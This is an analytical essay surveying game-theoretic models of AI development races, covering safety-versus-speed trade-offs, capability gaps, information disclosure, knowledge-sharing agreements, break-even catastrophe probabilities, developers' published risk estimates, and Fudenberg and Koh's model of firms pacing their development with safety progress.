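Two states tied at level 2 face a much better gamble. If both wait until one of them masters the technology, each has an even chance of losing, which is an expected loss of e/2. If a state instead deploys the weaker version and ends the race, the chance of disaster is only 1 in 14, or 7 percent. Tied states therefore deploy early once enmity is above 0.14. Solving the model for several levels of enmity gives the overall chance that the race ends in disaster:

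| Enmity | Leader's choice | Laggard's choice | Risk with a gap | Risk when tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Waits | Waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | Waits | Waits | 3% | 7% |
| 0.5 | Deploys the weaker version | Waits | 7% | 7% |
| 0.9 | Deploys the weaker version | Deploys | 41% | 7% |

### The close race and the desperate laggard

In a close race, each state deploys early because its rival might otherwise deploy first, but it can deploy a version it understands fairly well. A desperate laggard deploys a version it doesn't understand, because it expects to lose if it waits. In the last row of the table, the world would be much safer if the laggard caught up.

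Even a desperate laggard will deploy only if its technology is good enough to give it a real chance. If its attempts had only a 12 percent chance of ending the race, 11 out of 12 of those endings would be disasters, and it would deploy only if enmity were above about 0.94. A still weaker laggard would give up. Stafford and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a gap is more dangerous than a tie only when enmity multiplied by the laggard's chance of ending the race exceeds a threshold. They find the same pattern when a disaster harms only the state that caused it, and when more than two states compete.

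The danger can therefore rise and then fall as a laggard catches up. A laggard with no hope of winning does little harm, one that is capable but still behind may take big risks, and one that has drawn level can be more careful. Human players who fall behind in an experimental AI race also take more risks. Other countries could in principle make the world safer by helping the laggard catch up or by helping the leader get further ahead, but Stafford and colleagues caution against reading this as advice. Reducing enmity may be a better policy, and in their model it never increases the risk.

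Safety research is less reliable, because a small improvement can raise the overall risk. In another of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and the most powerful version a state can build has a 22 percent chance of causing a disaster. That deters both states from using it, and the overall risk is about 4 percent. If research lowers the chance of disaster from 22 to 16 percent, both states start deploying their most powerful versions immediately, and the overall risk rises to 17 percent. Economists call this risk compensation, as when drivers with better brakes drive faster. Further research would eventually bring the risk back down.

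### Does a leader spend its lead on safety?

In the table above, the leader waits only when enmity is low. At higher levels, it deploys the weaker version early instead of using its lead to master the technology first, because waiting would give the laggard time to catch up. Choosing the weaker version still gives up some power for safety. A leader may also deploy early to end the race before a reckless laggard causes a disaster.

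The leader is more cautious in Roussel and colleagues' model, where each state either races or pauses. A state that pauses can still win, more slowly but with no risk of catastrophe. A state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing one. If a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −3, two equally capable states that trusted each other would both keep to a pause under the model's setting for a fairly predictable race.

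If one state's lead is large enough that it wins 88 percent of the time when both pause, it does best by pausing, whatever the laggard does. But the laggard races, because racing while the leader pauses raises its own chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". The gap makes the leader more careful, but it also makes an agreement impossible without some penalty or reward for the laggard.

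How long a leader can afford to pause depends on where the follower's progress comes from. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a follower six months behind that needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. It takes longer than six months because the follower has been learning from the leader's discoveries, and has less to learn as it gets closer. If this learning initially contributes u times as much as the follower's own research, and the follower's own research continues at a constant speed, the leader can pause for

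(1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

times the length of its lead. With u = 3.9, so that about 80 percent of the follower's progress comes from the leader, the answer is twice the lead. A follower that had as much computing power as the leader and learned nothing from it would catch up in only 4.4 months.

The six- and 12-month figures are assumptions from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and Gan infers the follower's dependence on the leader from them. In that scenario, a 12-month pause by the leader alone, with safety research continuing, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent. The calculation assumes that whoever finishes first can end the danger from the other side. A lead gives a developer time to be careful, but the developer must still choose to use it that way.

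### When rivals can see the gap

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, as in Armstrong and colleagues', capabilities range from 0 to µ and a state's score is its capability minus its safety level. But the higher score no longer always wins. If a state's score is d higher than its rival's, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−md)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when m = 1, 62 percent when m = 5 and 88 percent when m = 20. The 2013 model corresponds to infinite decisiveness.

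Consider two states that know they are equally capable and have both chosen safety level s. If one lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Winning is worth es more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so it gains mesε/4. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk, so it loses ε/2. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

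s = 2/(me),

up to a maximum of 1. With e = 0.9, the states choose complete safety when m = 2, a safety level of 0.44 when m = 5, and 0.11 when m = 20. As decisiveness grows without limit, safety falls to zero.

If one state is ahead, the leader can afford to be more careful, and the laggard gains less by cutting precautions. For e = 0.9, the model gives these chances of disaster when both states know the size of the gap:

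| Capability gap | Moderately decisive race (m = 5) | Higher score always wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 44% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Revealing capabilities therefore leads states to compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but to cut their precautions if they turn out to be close. The second effect is much weaker when luck matters, because even a state that drops its precautions can't be sure of winning.

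When capabilities are private, weak states cause most of the danger, as in the 2013 model. Reducing decisiveness makes these states more careful, but not as quickly as it does two equal rivals who know each other's capabilities. Public information is therefore safer when the race is not very decisive, but private information can be safer when decisiveness is high. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, the switch happens at a decisiveness of about m = 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning.

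Even in a highly decisive race, the risk may be about the same whether capabilities are public or private. With the same µ and e, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 49 percent risk of disaster in both cases. The new model does preserve their finding that states are never more dangerous when they don't know even their own capabilities than when each knows only its own.

### Which kind of race is AI?

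A race's decisiveness probably changes as the technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty was much smaller, so the effect of extra effort was clearer. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the race had become more decisive, and therefore more dangerous. On this view, openness about AI capabilities would be most useful early in the race and might do harm late in it.

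They also give historical examples of how rivals respond to information about each other. In 1957 the United States believed it was far behind the Soviet Union in long-range missiles, partly because Soviet leaders exaggerated their progress, so it rapidly built more of its own. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented some of this build-up. Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a close rival, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite within four months.

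These examples fit the model but are weak evidence for it. The missile case involves false information as much as missing information, and building more missiles is not the same as taking fewer precautions with each one. In AI, a laboratory may also use its best systems internally before its rivals learn of them, so public information may be out of date.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) gives another reason to doubt the 2013 result, which assumes that developers know exactly what they must do to outdo each other. In practice, nobody knows exactly what a transformative AI system requires. The result also assumes that developers choose only once. In a repeated game, they could use what they learn to reward restraint or punish a breach, so information can make an agreement possible.

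### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

Stafford and Trager propose an agreement in which the leader shares some of its AI knowledge and, in return, the laggard gives up research towards transformative AI, a breakthrough that would give its owner a large and lasting advantage. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it passes on one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the agreement, both race from then on, a strategy known as a grim trigger.

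Both sides can benefit. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and the leader no longer has to worry about being overtaken. Both also face less risk from research accidents that harm everyone, because only one state is still doing research.

If ordinary AI advances aren't worth much, a laggard that is far enough behind may stop its research even without an agreement. But if they are valuable, it will keep going however far behind it is, and the leader has to offer something. In one example, research costs 1 per period and has a 40 percent chance of producing a discovery, and each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being the transformative one. The winner then gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. The agreement works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind:

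- At a gap of one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up.
- At a gap of two, both sides prefer the agreement.
- At a gap of three or more, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself.

Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect". The agreement can depend on high stakes. If the loser loses only 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard would accept the agreement at any gap, but the leader never shares because it has too little to fear from a race.

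Paying the laggard to stop may seem simpler, but the payments can unravel. The leader continues to learn while the laggard stands still, so the gap grows until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader has no reason to pay. A laggard that sees this coming will start racing before the payments stop, and a leader that expects this won't begin paying. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to comply. (For some other values, only payments work.)

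The agreement can also hold when one side can't observe the other. If the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research, the laggard still has to pay for that research, can't openly use the results, and may expose itself by causing an accident. Cheating isn't worth it if transformative AI is a long way off or accidents are harmful enough. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can promise to share one at fixed intervals, so that a missed delivery counts as a breach. But an honest leader may, through bad luck, run out of discoveries to share and unintentionally set off a race. Stafford and Trager test these two cases separately, so they don't show that the agreement would hold if neither side could observe the other.

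Their precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Several of these states were close enough to building a bomb to have bargaining power. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, and only nine have them. But historians disagree about how much the promise of technology mattered, and some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. The treaty also came with inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, so it is better evidence that states will trade knowledge for restraint with verification than without it.

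The model also leaves out how carefully the leader develops its own system. The laggard's restraint removes one source of accidents and some of the pressure to hurry, but the agreement doesn't require the leader to slow down. The laggard must also accept that its rival will get transformative AI first. A great power may find that hard to accept if it expects to be at its rival's mercy afterwards.

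## How much risk must rivals perceive before they hold back?

Most of these models treat the danger as a known number, but real developers have to guess it, and their guesses differ widely. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, the LessWrong post from August 2026, calculates how likely a catastrophe must seem before a developer would rather hold back, provided its rival does too.

### The break-even probability

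The post describes two sides, which may be countries or companies. Each either builds superintelligence or pauses. If neither builds, nothing happens and both get 0. A lone builder that keeps control of its system gains W, and its rival loses the same amount. With probability p the builder loses control, and then both sides lose D. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first system matters. The expected payoffs are:

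| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 0 | −(1 − p)W − pD |
| Developer builds | (1 − p)W − pD | −pD |

In the bottom right-hand cell, the chances of winning W and losing W cancel out, which leaves only the catastrophe.

Suppose the rival pauses. Building alone pays only if (1 − p)W is greater than pD, so the developer does better to pause if

p > W/(W + D).

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good (D = 9W), the threshold is 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. Below the threshold the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it the race is an assurance game. The RAND model has a similar threshold, but it combines the probability and size of the harm in a single number, c. In the present model, a higher p makes a catastrophe more likely and also makes the builder less likely to enjoy its prize.

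The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued that nuclear deterrence is a poor guide to AGI. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but people worried about safety think that building AGI is the same as setting it off. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". By the formula, the threshold is 50% only if a catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good.

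The loser's payoff doesn't appear in the formula, even though Ash's main fear was losing to a rival that builds in secret. This is because the threshold compares building alone with mutual pausing, and the developer doesn't lose the race in either case. The fear of losing matters only if the rival builds, and building is then better than pausing by (1 − p)W, however large D is.

A worse defeat therefore can't turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does increase the trust that an agreement requires. By the general formula for an assurance game, a developer should pause if it thinks the probability that its rival will pause is above

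(1 − p)W/(pD).

If a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning is good (D = 9W) and the risk of one is 20 percent, a developer has to be at least 44 percent sure that its rival will hold back before holding back itself. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, it would have to be at least 62 percent sure.

As in the RAND model, the need for trust depends on how much danger a second builder adds. If the loser's system could also cause a catastrophe, and the two risks were independent, a developer would do best to pause whatever its rival did once p exceeded W/D. When D = 9W, W/D is 11 percent, only just above the threshold for an assurance game. Grace (2026) similarly argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish player.

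All these thresholds depend on the ratio of D to W, which nobody can measure. The LessWrong post describes nine to one as conservative, because a catastrophe would end human control of the future and probably kill everyone. One commenter objects that the gain from winning could equal or exceed the loss from a catastrophe, since the winner could use the resources of the reachable universe to pursue its own values. If the gain were twice the loss, the threshold would be 67 percent.

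The commenter doubts that real decision-makers think on that scale, but suggests they may think about their own lives. Getting superintelligence soon could determine whether a person dies of old age or lives more or less forever. The strength of this objection depends on what a pause gives up. W is the gain from winning compared with mutual pausing, so if a pause only postpones safe AI, most of the benefits still arrive. But a leader who expects to die before then would still lose them.

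### Why a shared catastrophe can drop out of the decision

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the harm from a shared catastrophe cancels out when a developer compares winning with losing. David Tan concludes that rivals deploy AGI even when they expect doing so to leave them worse off, which seems to contradict the LessWrong post.

If we ignore development costs and assume the loser gets no share of the prize, the developer that deploys first expects (1 − p)W − pD, and the other expects −pD. Deploying first is therefore better by (1 − p)W, which does not depend on D.

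Let W = 10, D = 90 and p = 20 percent. The first developer to deploy expects −10 and the other −18, a difference of 8. If D rises to 900, they expect −172 and −180, and the difference is still 8. Tan calls the conditions under which developers deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region". With the same simplifications, this region begins where p exceeds W/(W + D), the same threshold as in the LessWrong post. Above that threshold, a mutual pause is stable in the LessWrong model, but developers in Tan's model still race at an expected loss.

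The difference arises because the models compare deployment with different alternatives. Tan compares deploying with letting a rival deploy an equally dangerous system at the same moment. Tan acknowledges this assumption and describes the rival's acceleration as the default once a race is under way. Tan says that Abraham and colleagues' model applies before the race begins.

If the rival would otherwise have waited, the risk of catastrophe doesn't cancel out. It counts in full, because deploying gives the developer an expected payoff of −10 and waiting gives it 0. The risk may not cancel out even if the rival is certain to deploy, as long as it would do so later. In Tan's model, the risk falls as safety research continues. Suppose it falls from 20 to 10 percent by the time the rival deploys. Losing to that rival then has an expected payoff of −9, which is better than the −10 from winning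 now.

In both models, a developer should build if its rival is about to. They differ only on whether a developer can ever have reason to think that its rival will wait. A "warning shot", a limited disaster that frightened everyone, might slow the race even without new rules, and Tan goes too far in concluding that it would not. If the disaster raised each side's estimate of D from 90 to 900, the confidence each needed that its rival would wait would fall from 44 to 4 percent. It would still be an equilibrium for both to build, so the race might continue, but an agreement would require much less trust.

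### When one developer is less worried

Now suppose the two developers perceive different risks. One thinks the risk is 20 percent, the other thinks it is 5 percent, and D = 9W. With W = 10, the less worried developer expects to gain 5 by building alone, so it builds regardless of what its rival does. The more worried developer then expects −18 if it builds and −26 if it pauses, so it builds too, although it would have preferred a mutual pause.

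The developer that perceives less risk therefore determines the outcome. This problem grows with the number of developers. If each of five developers has an independent 80 percent chance of seeing a risk above the threshold, the chance that all five do is only 33 percent. Developers may also value the outcomes differently. One that cares more about winning has a higher threshold and may build at a risk that would stop the others.

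A developer's decision to build alone depends on the risk it attributes to its own system. Two developers could both think that AI is very dangerous in general and still race, because each trusts its own precautions. Tan shows how this belief adds to the pressure to race. If a developer puts its own risk at 10 percent and its rival's at 20 percent, it expects a payoff of 0 from deploying first and −18 from letting its rival deploy first. If D rises from 90 to 900, the advantage of deploying first grows from 18 to 99. Fear of a catastrophe can therefore make a developer hurry if it is sure that its rival won't wait.

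Two worried developers may still race if neither knows that the other is worried. Suppose both put the risk at 20 percent, so each must be at least 44 percent sure that its rival will pause before it pauses too. If each sees only a 40 percent chance that the other is worried, both build. If each sees a 60 percent chance, a pause is possible, but only if each is also at least 74 percent sure that a worried rival would pause. The rival's decision depends in the same way on how likely it thinks the first developer is to be worried.

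Public statements don't reliably show what rivals believe. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Expressions of alarm aren't fully credible either. A developer that plans to build does better if its rival pauses, so it gains by appearing worried whether or not it is. Signals between countries are even harder to read. According to the LessWrong post, Xi Jinping referred to "loss of control" risks in a recent speech, but an outsider can't easily tell what this means.

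Evidence that both sides can check is more useful. Before the first atomic test, people seriously feared that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, until calculations showed that the probability was small. The LessWrong post points out that a high enough probability would have made the decision not to build the bomb an assurance game. No comparable calculation exists for superintelligence.

### When is a moratorium in a state's own interest?

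Roussel and colleagues fix the risk from racing at 15 percent and vary the cost of a catastrophe instead. Four variables determine whether the two states in their model race or choose a moratorium on superintelligence:

- the capability gap between them;
- the winner's advantage, from 0 if coming second safely is as good as winning to 1 if the winner takes everything;
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, as a multiple of the value of a safe win;
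- technological uncertainty, σ, which makes both a lead and a burst of speed less decisive.

Let a be the winner's advantage, r the risk from racing and L a state's chance of losing if both pause. If its rival pauses, a state does better to pause when

C > (a/r)(1 − e^(−r/σ))L − 1.

If its rival races, it does better to pause when

C > (a(1 − r)/r)(e^(r/σ) − 1)L − 1.

For equal states in a fairly predictable, winner-takes-all race (a = 1 and σ = 0.1), the two thresholds are 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6 both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in an assurance game, and above 8.9 each pauses even if the other doesn't. The formulas give these results when one variable changes at a time:

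| | C at which a mutual pause becomes an equilibrium | C at which it becomes the only equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, a = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (a = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Leader wins 88% of the time if both pause | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Uncertainty makes a pause easier because racing improves a state's chances by less. In this example with a capability gap, the leader pauses once C exceeds about 1.4, whatever the laggard does, but the laggard races until C exceeds 3.6. When the laggard decides to pause, it doesn't need to trust the leader.

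The threshold of 1.6 is much lower than those in the LessWrong post partly because it uses a different scale. When both outcomes are measured against mutual pausing, a catastrophe at this threshold is 4.2 times as bad as winning is good. The LessWrong formula requires a ratio of 5.7 at the same 15 percent risk. The remaining difference arises because a state that races alone wins only 82 percent of the time in Roussel and colleagues' model, whereas a lone builder in the LessWrong post always finishes first.

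A state that pauses alone therefore still has an 18 percent chance of winning safely, which gives the less worried rival less influence over the outcome. If one state's estimate of C is above 8.9 and the other's is below 1.6, the first still pauses. Roussel and colleagues give both states the same C. They leave differing beliefs for future work, along with races that unfold over time, in which the threshold for pausing may change.

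They think that the conditions for a moratorium are limited but improving. Their evidence includes the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and attracted over 30,000 signatures, polls showing public concern, and the AI safety institutes that governments began to set up that year. These are signs of rising concern, but they don't show how much governments would give up, because a state gives up very little by setting up an institute compared with pausing.

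### What developers' leaders have estimated

Several senior people at AI companies have given figures that could serve as values of p. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports estimates from Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, which Tan's citations date to 2023 and 2024. Sam Altman told a reporter on Capitol Hill that the odds were "very low" but declined to give even a range (TMZ, *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity*, 2026). Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Anthropic's head of alignment science, and Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, reports a lecture by Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

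The last column of the table uses the LessWrong formula to show how bad a catastrophe would have to be, compared with the value of winning, for a developer with that estimate to pause if its rival paused.

| | Date | Estimate | Pauses if D is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 2023 | 10–25% chance of a catastrophic outcome | 3W to 9W |
| Musk, founder of xAI | 2024 | About 20% | 4W |
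| Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | July 2026 | "Very low" | Unknown |
| Anthropic's head of alignment science | September 2026 | More than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade | 9W or less |
| Christiano | November 2026 | About 50% chance of an AI takeover if developers build as fast as they can | W |

Christiano's figure is the closest to p, because it is the risk from racing at full speed. In the same lecture, he put the chance that AI misalignment would leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally within a year at "maybe 20 percent". Two months earlier, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported Christiano's view that there was a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

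The other estimates are harder to use. They include futures in which developers slow down or take good precautions, so they may understate the danger of a reckless race. They may also overstate the risk that leaders attribute to their own systems. As Scribner notes, some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave a figure of 10 to 20 percent in August 2026 but called any such number a wild guess. Shendruk objects that the figures sound scientific although no data support them. The estimates are still useful as evidence of what these people believe, because the models take beliefs as inputs.

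The LessWrong post concludes from such estimates that, given what the leaders themselves believe, cooperation with China should be possible. For that to hold, they must think a catastrophe is bad enough compared with winning, and the table shows that this is a modest requirement for anyone who puts the risk at 20 percent. Chinese developers or their government must also be worried enough, and none of the estimates comes from them.

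Wilkins finds it strange that someone with Christiano's views would help to run an AI company. The models make it less strange, because a developer that is sure its rivals will build does better to build too, however worried it is. Amodei, whose company is still building, said in September 2026, "We need to slow down" (CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026)). A worried developer in an assurance game could consistently build while calling for a slowdown, but so could a developer in a prisoner's dilemma, because it would also like its rivals to slow down.

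If Altman's "very low" means a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, a developer with that view would join a mutual pause only if it thought a catastrophe was more than 99 times as bad as winning is good. Altman's rivals don't know what probability he has in mind or how bad he thinks a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning, so they can't tell from his answer whether OpenAI would pause if they did.

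## Can rivals keep to a slower pace over time without an enforcer?

An agreement may hold without an enforcer if the developers repeatedly choose how fast to go, because each can retaliate against a breach. The simplest threat is the grim trigger, under which the first breach ends cooperation permanently.

Take the earlier payoffs, where mutual payment of the safety cost earns each developer 6, mutual skipping 2 and skipping alone 8. A breach gains 2 at once, but costs 4 in every later round, because the developers now get 2 instead of 6. If another round follows with probability δ, a developer can expect δ/(1 − δ) more rounds. The grim trigger therefore deters a breach if

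δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P),

which is one-third here.

A general result in game theory, the folk theorem, shows that patient enough players can sustain cooperation if they don't know when the game will end. If both developers know that round 10 is the last, each skips precautions in it, since nobody can punish them afterwards. Because they will skip in round 10 whatever happens in round 9, they skip in round 9 too, and so on back to the first round. Even without a known end, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, since two developers that always expect each other to defect will go on defecting.

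### A race that may end in any round

Abraham and colleagues doubt that the standard argument fits the AI race, because AGI arrives only once and may leave the loser no later round in which to retaliate. They therefore repeat their one-shot model until AGI arrives. In each round, there is a probability p that AGI doesn't arrive and the two countries choose again. Otherwise, they receive the payoffs from the one-shot game, where k is the gain from accelerating and c is the shared harm.

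In rounds without AGI, the countries still earn something from ordinary AI. Each gets C if both hold back and D if both accelerate, and a country that accelerates alone gets F. Rearranged, their condition for a grim trigger to sustain restraint is

c + (p/(1 − p))(C − D) > (1 − p)k + p(F − D).

The left side is what a country loses by breaking the agreement. Both countries accelerate from then on, so AGI is certain to bring the harm c whenever it arrives. They also give up the difference between C and D in each round until then. The right side is what the country gains in the round when it cheats, either a better chance of winning or a higher interim profit.

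When k = 1.2 and c = 1, the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the game is repeated and interim profits are the same whatever the countries do, restraint holds when p is above one-sixth. Cheating gives a country only one round's head start, which helps only if AGI arrives in that round, but it brings on the whole harm. This result depends on the threat of retaliation. Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that fix their pace at the start and never react, and with equal interim profits these accelerate at any value of p.

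Now suppose that accelerating alone is lucrative, with C = 1, D = 0.8 and F = 2. Restraint then requires p to be above one-half. If mutual acceleration also earns more than mutual restraint while the race lasts, with D = 1.2, no value of p is high enough. A long race therefore helps only if mutual restraint earns more during it, which is far from obvious because faster development usually means better products to sell.

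Two features of the model probably make restraint look easier than it is. Accelerating doesn't bring AGI any sooner in the model, although that is why developers accelerate. And p never changes, whereas real developers may be able to tell when AGI is close. If both countries know that it will arrive by a certain round, and interim profits are equal, the agreement fails in that round and therefore in every earlier one. David Tan similarly argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that verifying research slows a race during development but makes the final stage less stable.

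### Keeping pace with safety

The main model of sustained restraint comes from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh published in September 2026, as AI company leaders were calling for a slower pace. It describes two firms that keep developing AI and earning profits until a disaster stops them. The model has no final stage, and neither firm can win outright.

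Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a steady rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. If that firm goes above it, both firms face a risk of disaster, called the hazard, which may grow as the firm gets further above the threshold. Pacing means developing at speed g to stay exactly on the threshold.

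A firm's profit at any moment is

exp(α × its own capability − β × its rival's capability),

where α is greater than β. The firm's own progress raises its profit, and its rival's progress lowers it by a smaller proportion. The firms discount future profits at the rate r. In Fudenberg and Koh's worked example, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, so profits grow at these rates:

| | Growth rate of the firm's profit | In the example |
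|---|---|---|
| Both race | α − β | 1 |
| Both pace | g(α − β) | 0.5 |
| Firm races, rival paces | α − gβ | 1.5 |
| Firm paces, rival races | gα − β | 0 |

The hazard in the example is zero at the threshold and rises by about 6.4 for each unit of distance above it. Fudenberg and Koh summarise this changing hazard as an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold worth the same to the firms, which is 0.9 in this example.

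An income that grows at rate x under a constant hazard h, discounted at rate r, is worth 1/(r + h − x) times its starting level. For two firms that start tied at the threshold, mutual pacing is therefore worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.400 and mutual racing is worth 1/(3 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.345, so both firms prefer mutual pacing.

### Three regions

Whether they will pace depends on how the effective hazard compares with two cutoffs:

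| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is the profit growth the firms give up when both slow from full speed to g. If the hazard is below this cutoff, mutual racing is worth more than mutual pacing. A firm that races gets at least the value of mutual racing whatever its rival does, so it won't agree to stay at the slower pace forever.

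The upper cutoff is the growth that a firm gives up when it slows and its rival doesn't. It is higher than the lower cutoff by (1 − g)β, because a firm that slows alone doesn't benefit from a slower rival. Above the upper cutoff, the danger is so great that a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never will, so perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium.

With an effective hazard of 0.9, the example is in the middle region, where the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. Suppose the leader is on the threshold and the follower is 0.1 behind. If the leader paces, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. What the leader's income is worth, per unit of its current profit, then depends on what happens next:

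- If both firms pace from then on, the leader gets 0.370.
- If the leader had raced from the start, it would have got 0.345.
- If the leader paces, but the follower is committed to racing and the leader has to resume the race after losing its lead, it gets 0.340.

The middle region resembles the assurance game, although the leader risks little by trusting its rival. If the leader slows down, it gains 0.025 if the follower also paces after catching up and loses 0.005 if not, so it should slow down if it thinks the chance of the follower pacing is more than about one in six. This calculation is only a rough guide, because Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm knows the other's strategy. Still, it suggests that an announcement by both firms that they will pace might help a lot in the middle region, even if nobody could enforce it.

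### What the follower does

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, and then both firms move at speed g. The follower's racing does no harm in the model, because only the more capable firm creates danger. It also shortens the leader's wait. If the follower moved more slowly, the leader would have less reason to let it catch up.

For the same reason, a large lead makes pacing harder. With the example's numbers, a leader on the threshold would do better to race forever than to start waiting immediately if it is more than about 0.29 ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a long lead makes the leader more careful because it can be safer and still win. In the model discussed here, the race never ends, and a leader with a long lead must give up more before it has a partner to pace with.

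If two firms are level with each other and already above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up, but only if it is not too far behind. In the example, they wait if the gap is at most about 0.65. If the gap is larger, the wait would be so long and dangerous that they keep racing.

### Why more danger can mean less risk

Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patience all favour pacing. Faster safety progress makes racing less dangerous, but it also means that firms give up much less speed by keeping pace with safety. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the effective hazard falls from 0.9 to about 0.45, but the cutoffs fall further, to 0.2 and 0.4. Of the two equilibria, only pacing then survives.

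Faster safety progress does not always rule out racing. If the hazard rose by less than 4 per unit of distance instead of 6.4, perpetual racing would remain an equilibrium no matter how close g came to 1.

Patience matters because the hazard is highest late in a race. If the discount rate falls from 3 to 2, the firms give more weight to those later dangers, and the effective hazard rises from 0.9 to about 1.12, which is above the upper cutoff. With a constant hazard, patience does not change the three regions.

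A higher hazard makes racing less attractive and leaves the value of pacing unchanged. So although safety research that raises the threshold faster encourages restraint, research that only reduces the danger of being above the threshold can undermine it. If such research cut the effective hazard from 0.9 to 0.4, two firms that had been pacing in complete safety would have reason to race. A race that never stops eventually ends in disaster, but the firms accept this because they discount the distant future.

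### Do threats add anything?

The equilibria so far are Markov perfect, meaning that the firms' choices depend only on the current state, which consists of their two capabilities and the safety threshold. The firms therefore don't punish each other for past racing. If one races for a while and the other catches up near the threshold, they go back to pacing. Fudenberg and Koh also study subgame perfect equilibria, in which firms may respond to the whole history of play but can't make threats that they would not want to carry out.

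One such strategy is a grim trigger, in which both firms pace until either one stops, and then both race forever. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this strategy sustains permanent pacing if and only if each firm values mutual pacing at least as much as mutual racing. With the profit formula above, that is the same condition as before, so the threat doesn't make pacing possible at any lower level of danger. But it also works for many other profit formulas.

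The condition is this simple because, in Fudenberg and Koh's basic model, a firm's rival sees and responds to a breach immediately. Cheating therefore only replaces mutual pacing with mutual racing and gives the firm no head start, whereas a country that cheats in the RAND model gets a head start of a full round.

Firms that base their choices on past play can also sustain arrangements that are worse for everyone else. If the hazard is constant and in the middle region, and the firms are patient enough that r plus the hazard is below α, there is an equilibrium in which they take turns at risky development. Each firm tolerates the other's turn in order to get its own, and both get a higher payoff than they would from pacing. Cooperation between the firms therefore does not guarantee safety, because the public bears the added danger and gets no share of the profits.

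Below the lower cutoff, responding to history may not help at all. Fudenberg and Koh prove that firms race in every equilibrium if they start level on the threshold and r plus the effective hazard also exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β). This bound is 5 when α = 2 and β = 1, so the proof doesn't cover firms as patient as those in the example.

### What the pacing result leaves out

The most important assumption is that the race has no finish line. The firms can wait for evidence of a breach because a small lead is never decisive. If one firm could win permanently, it would have the same reason to cheat as the countries in the RAND model.

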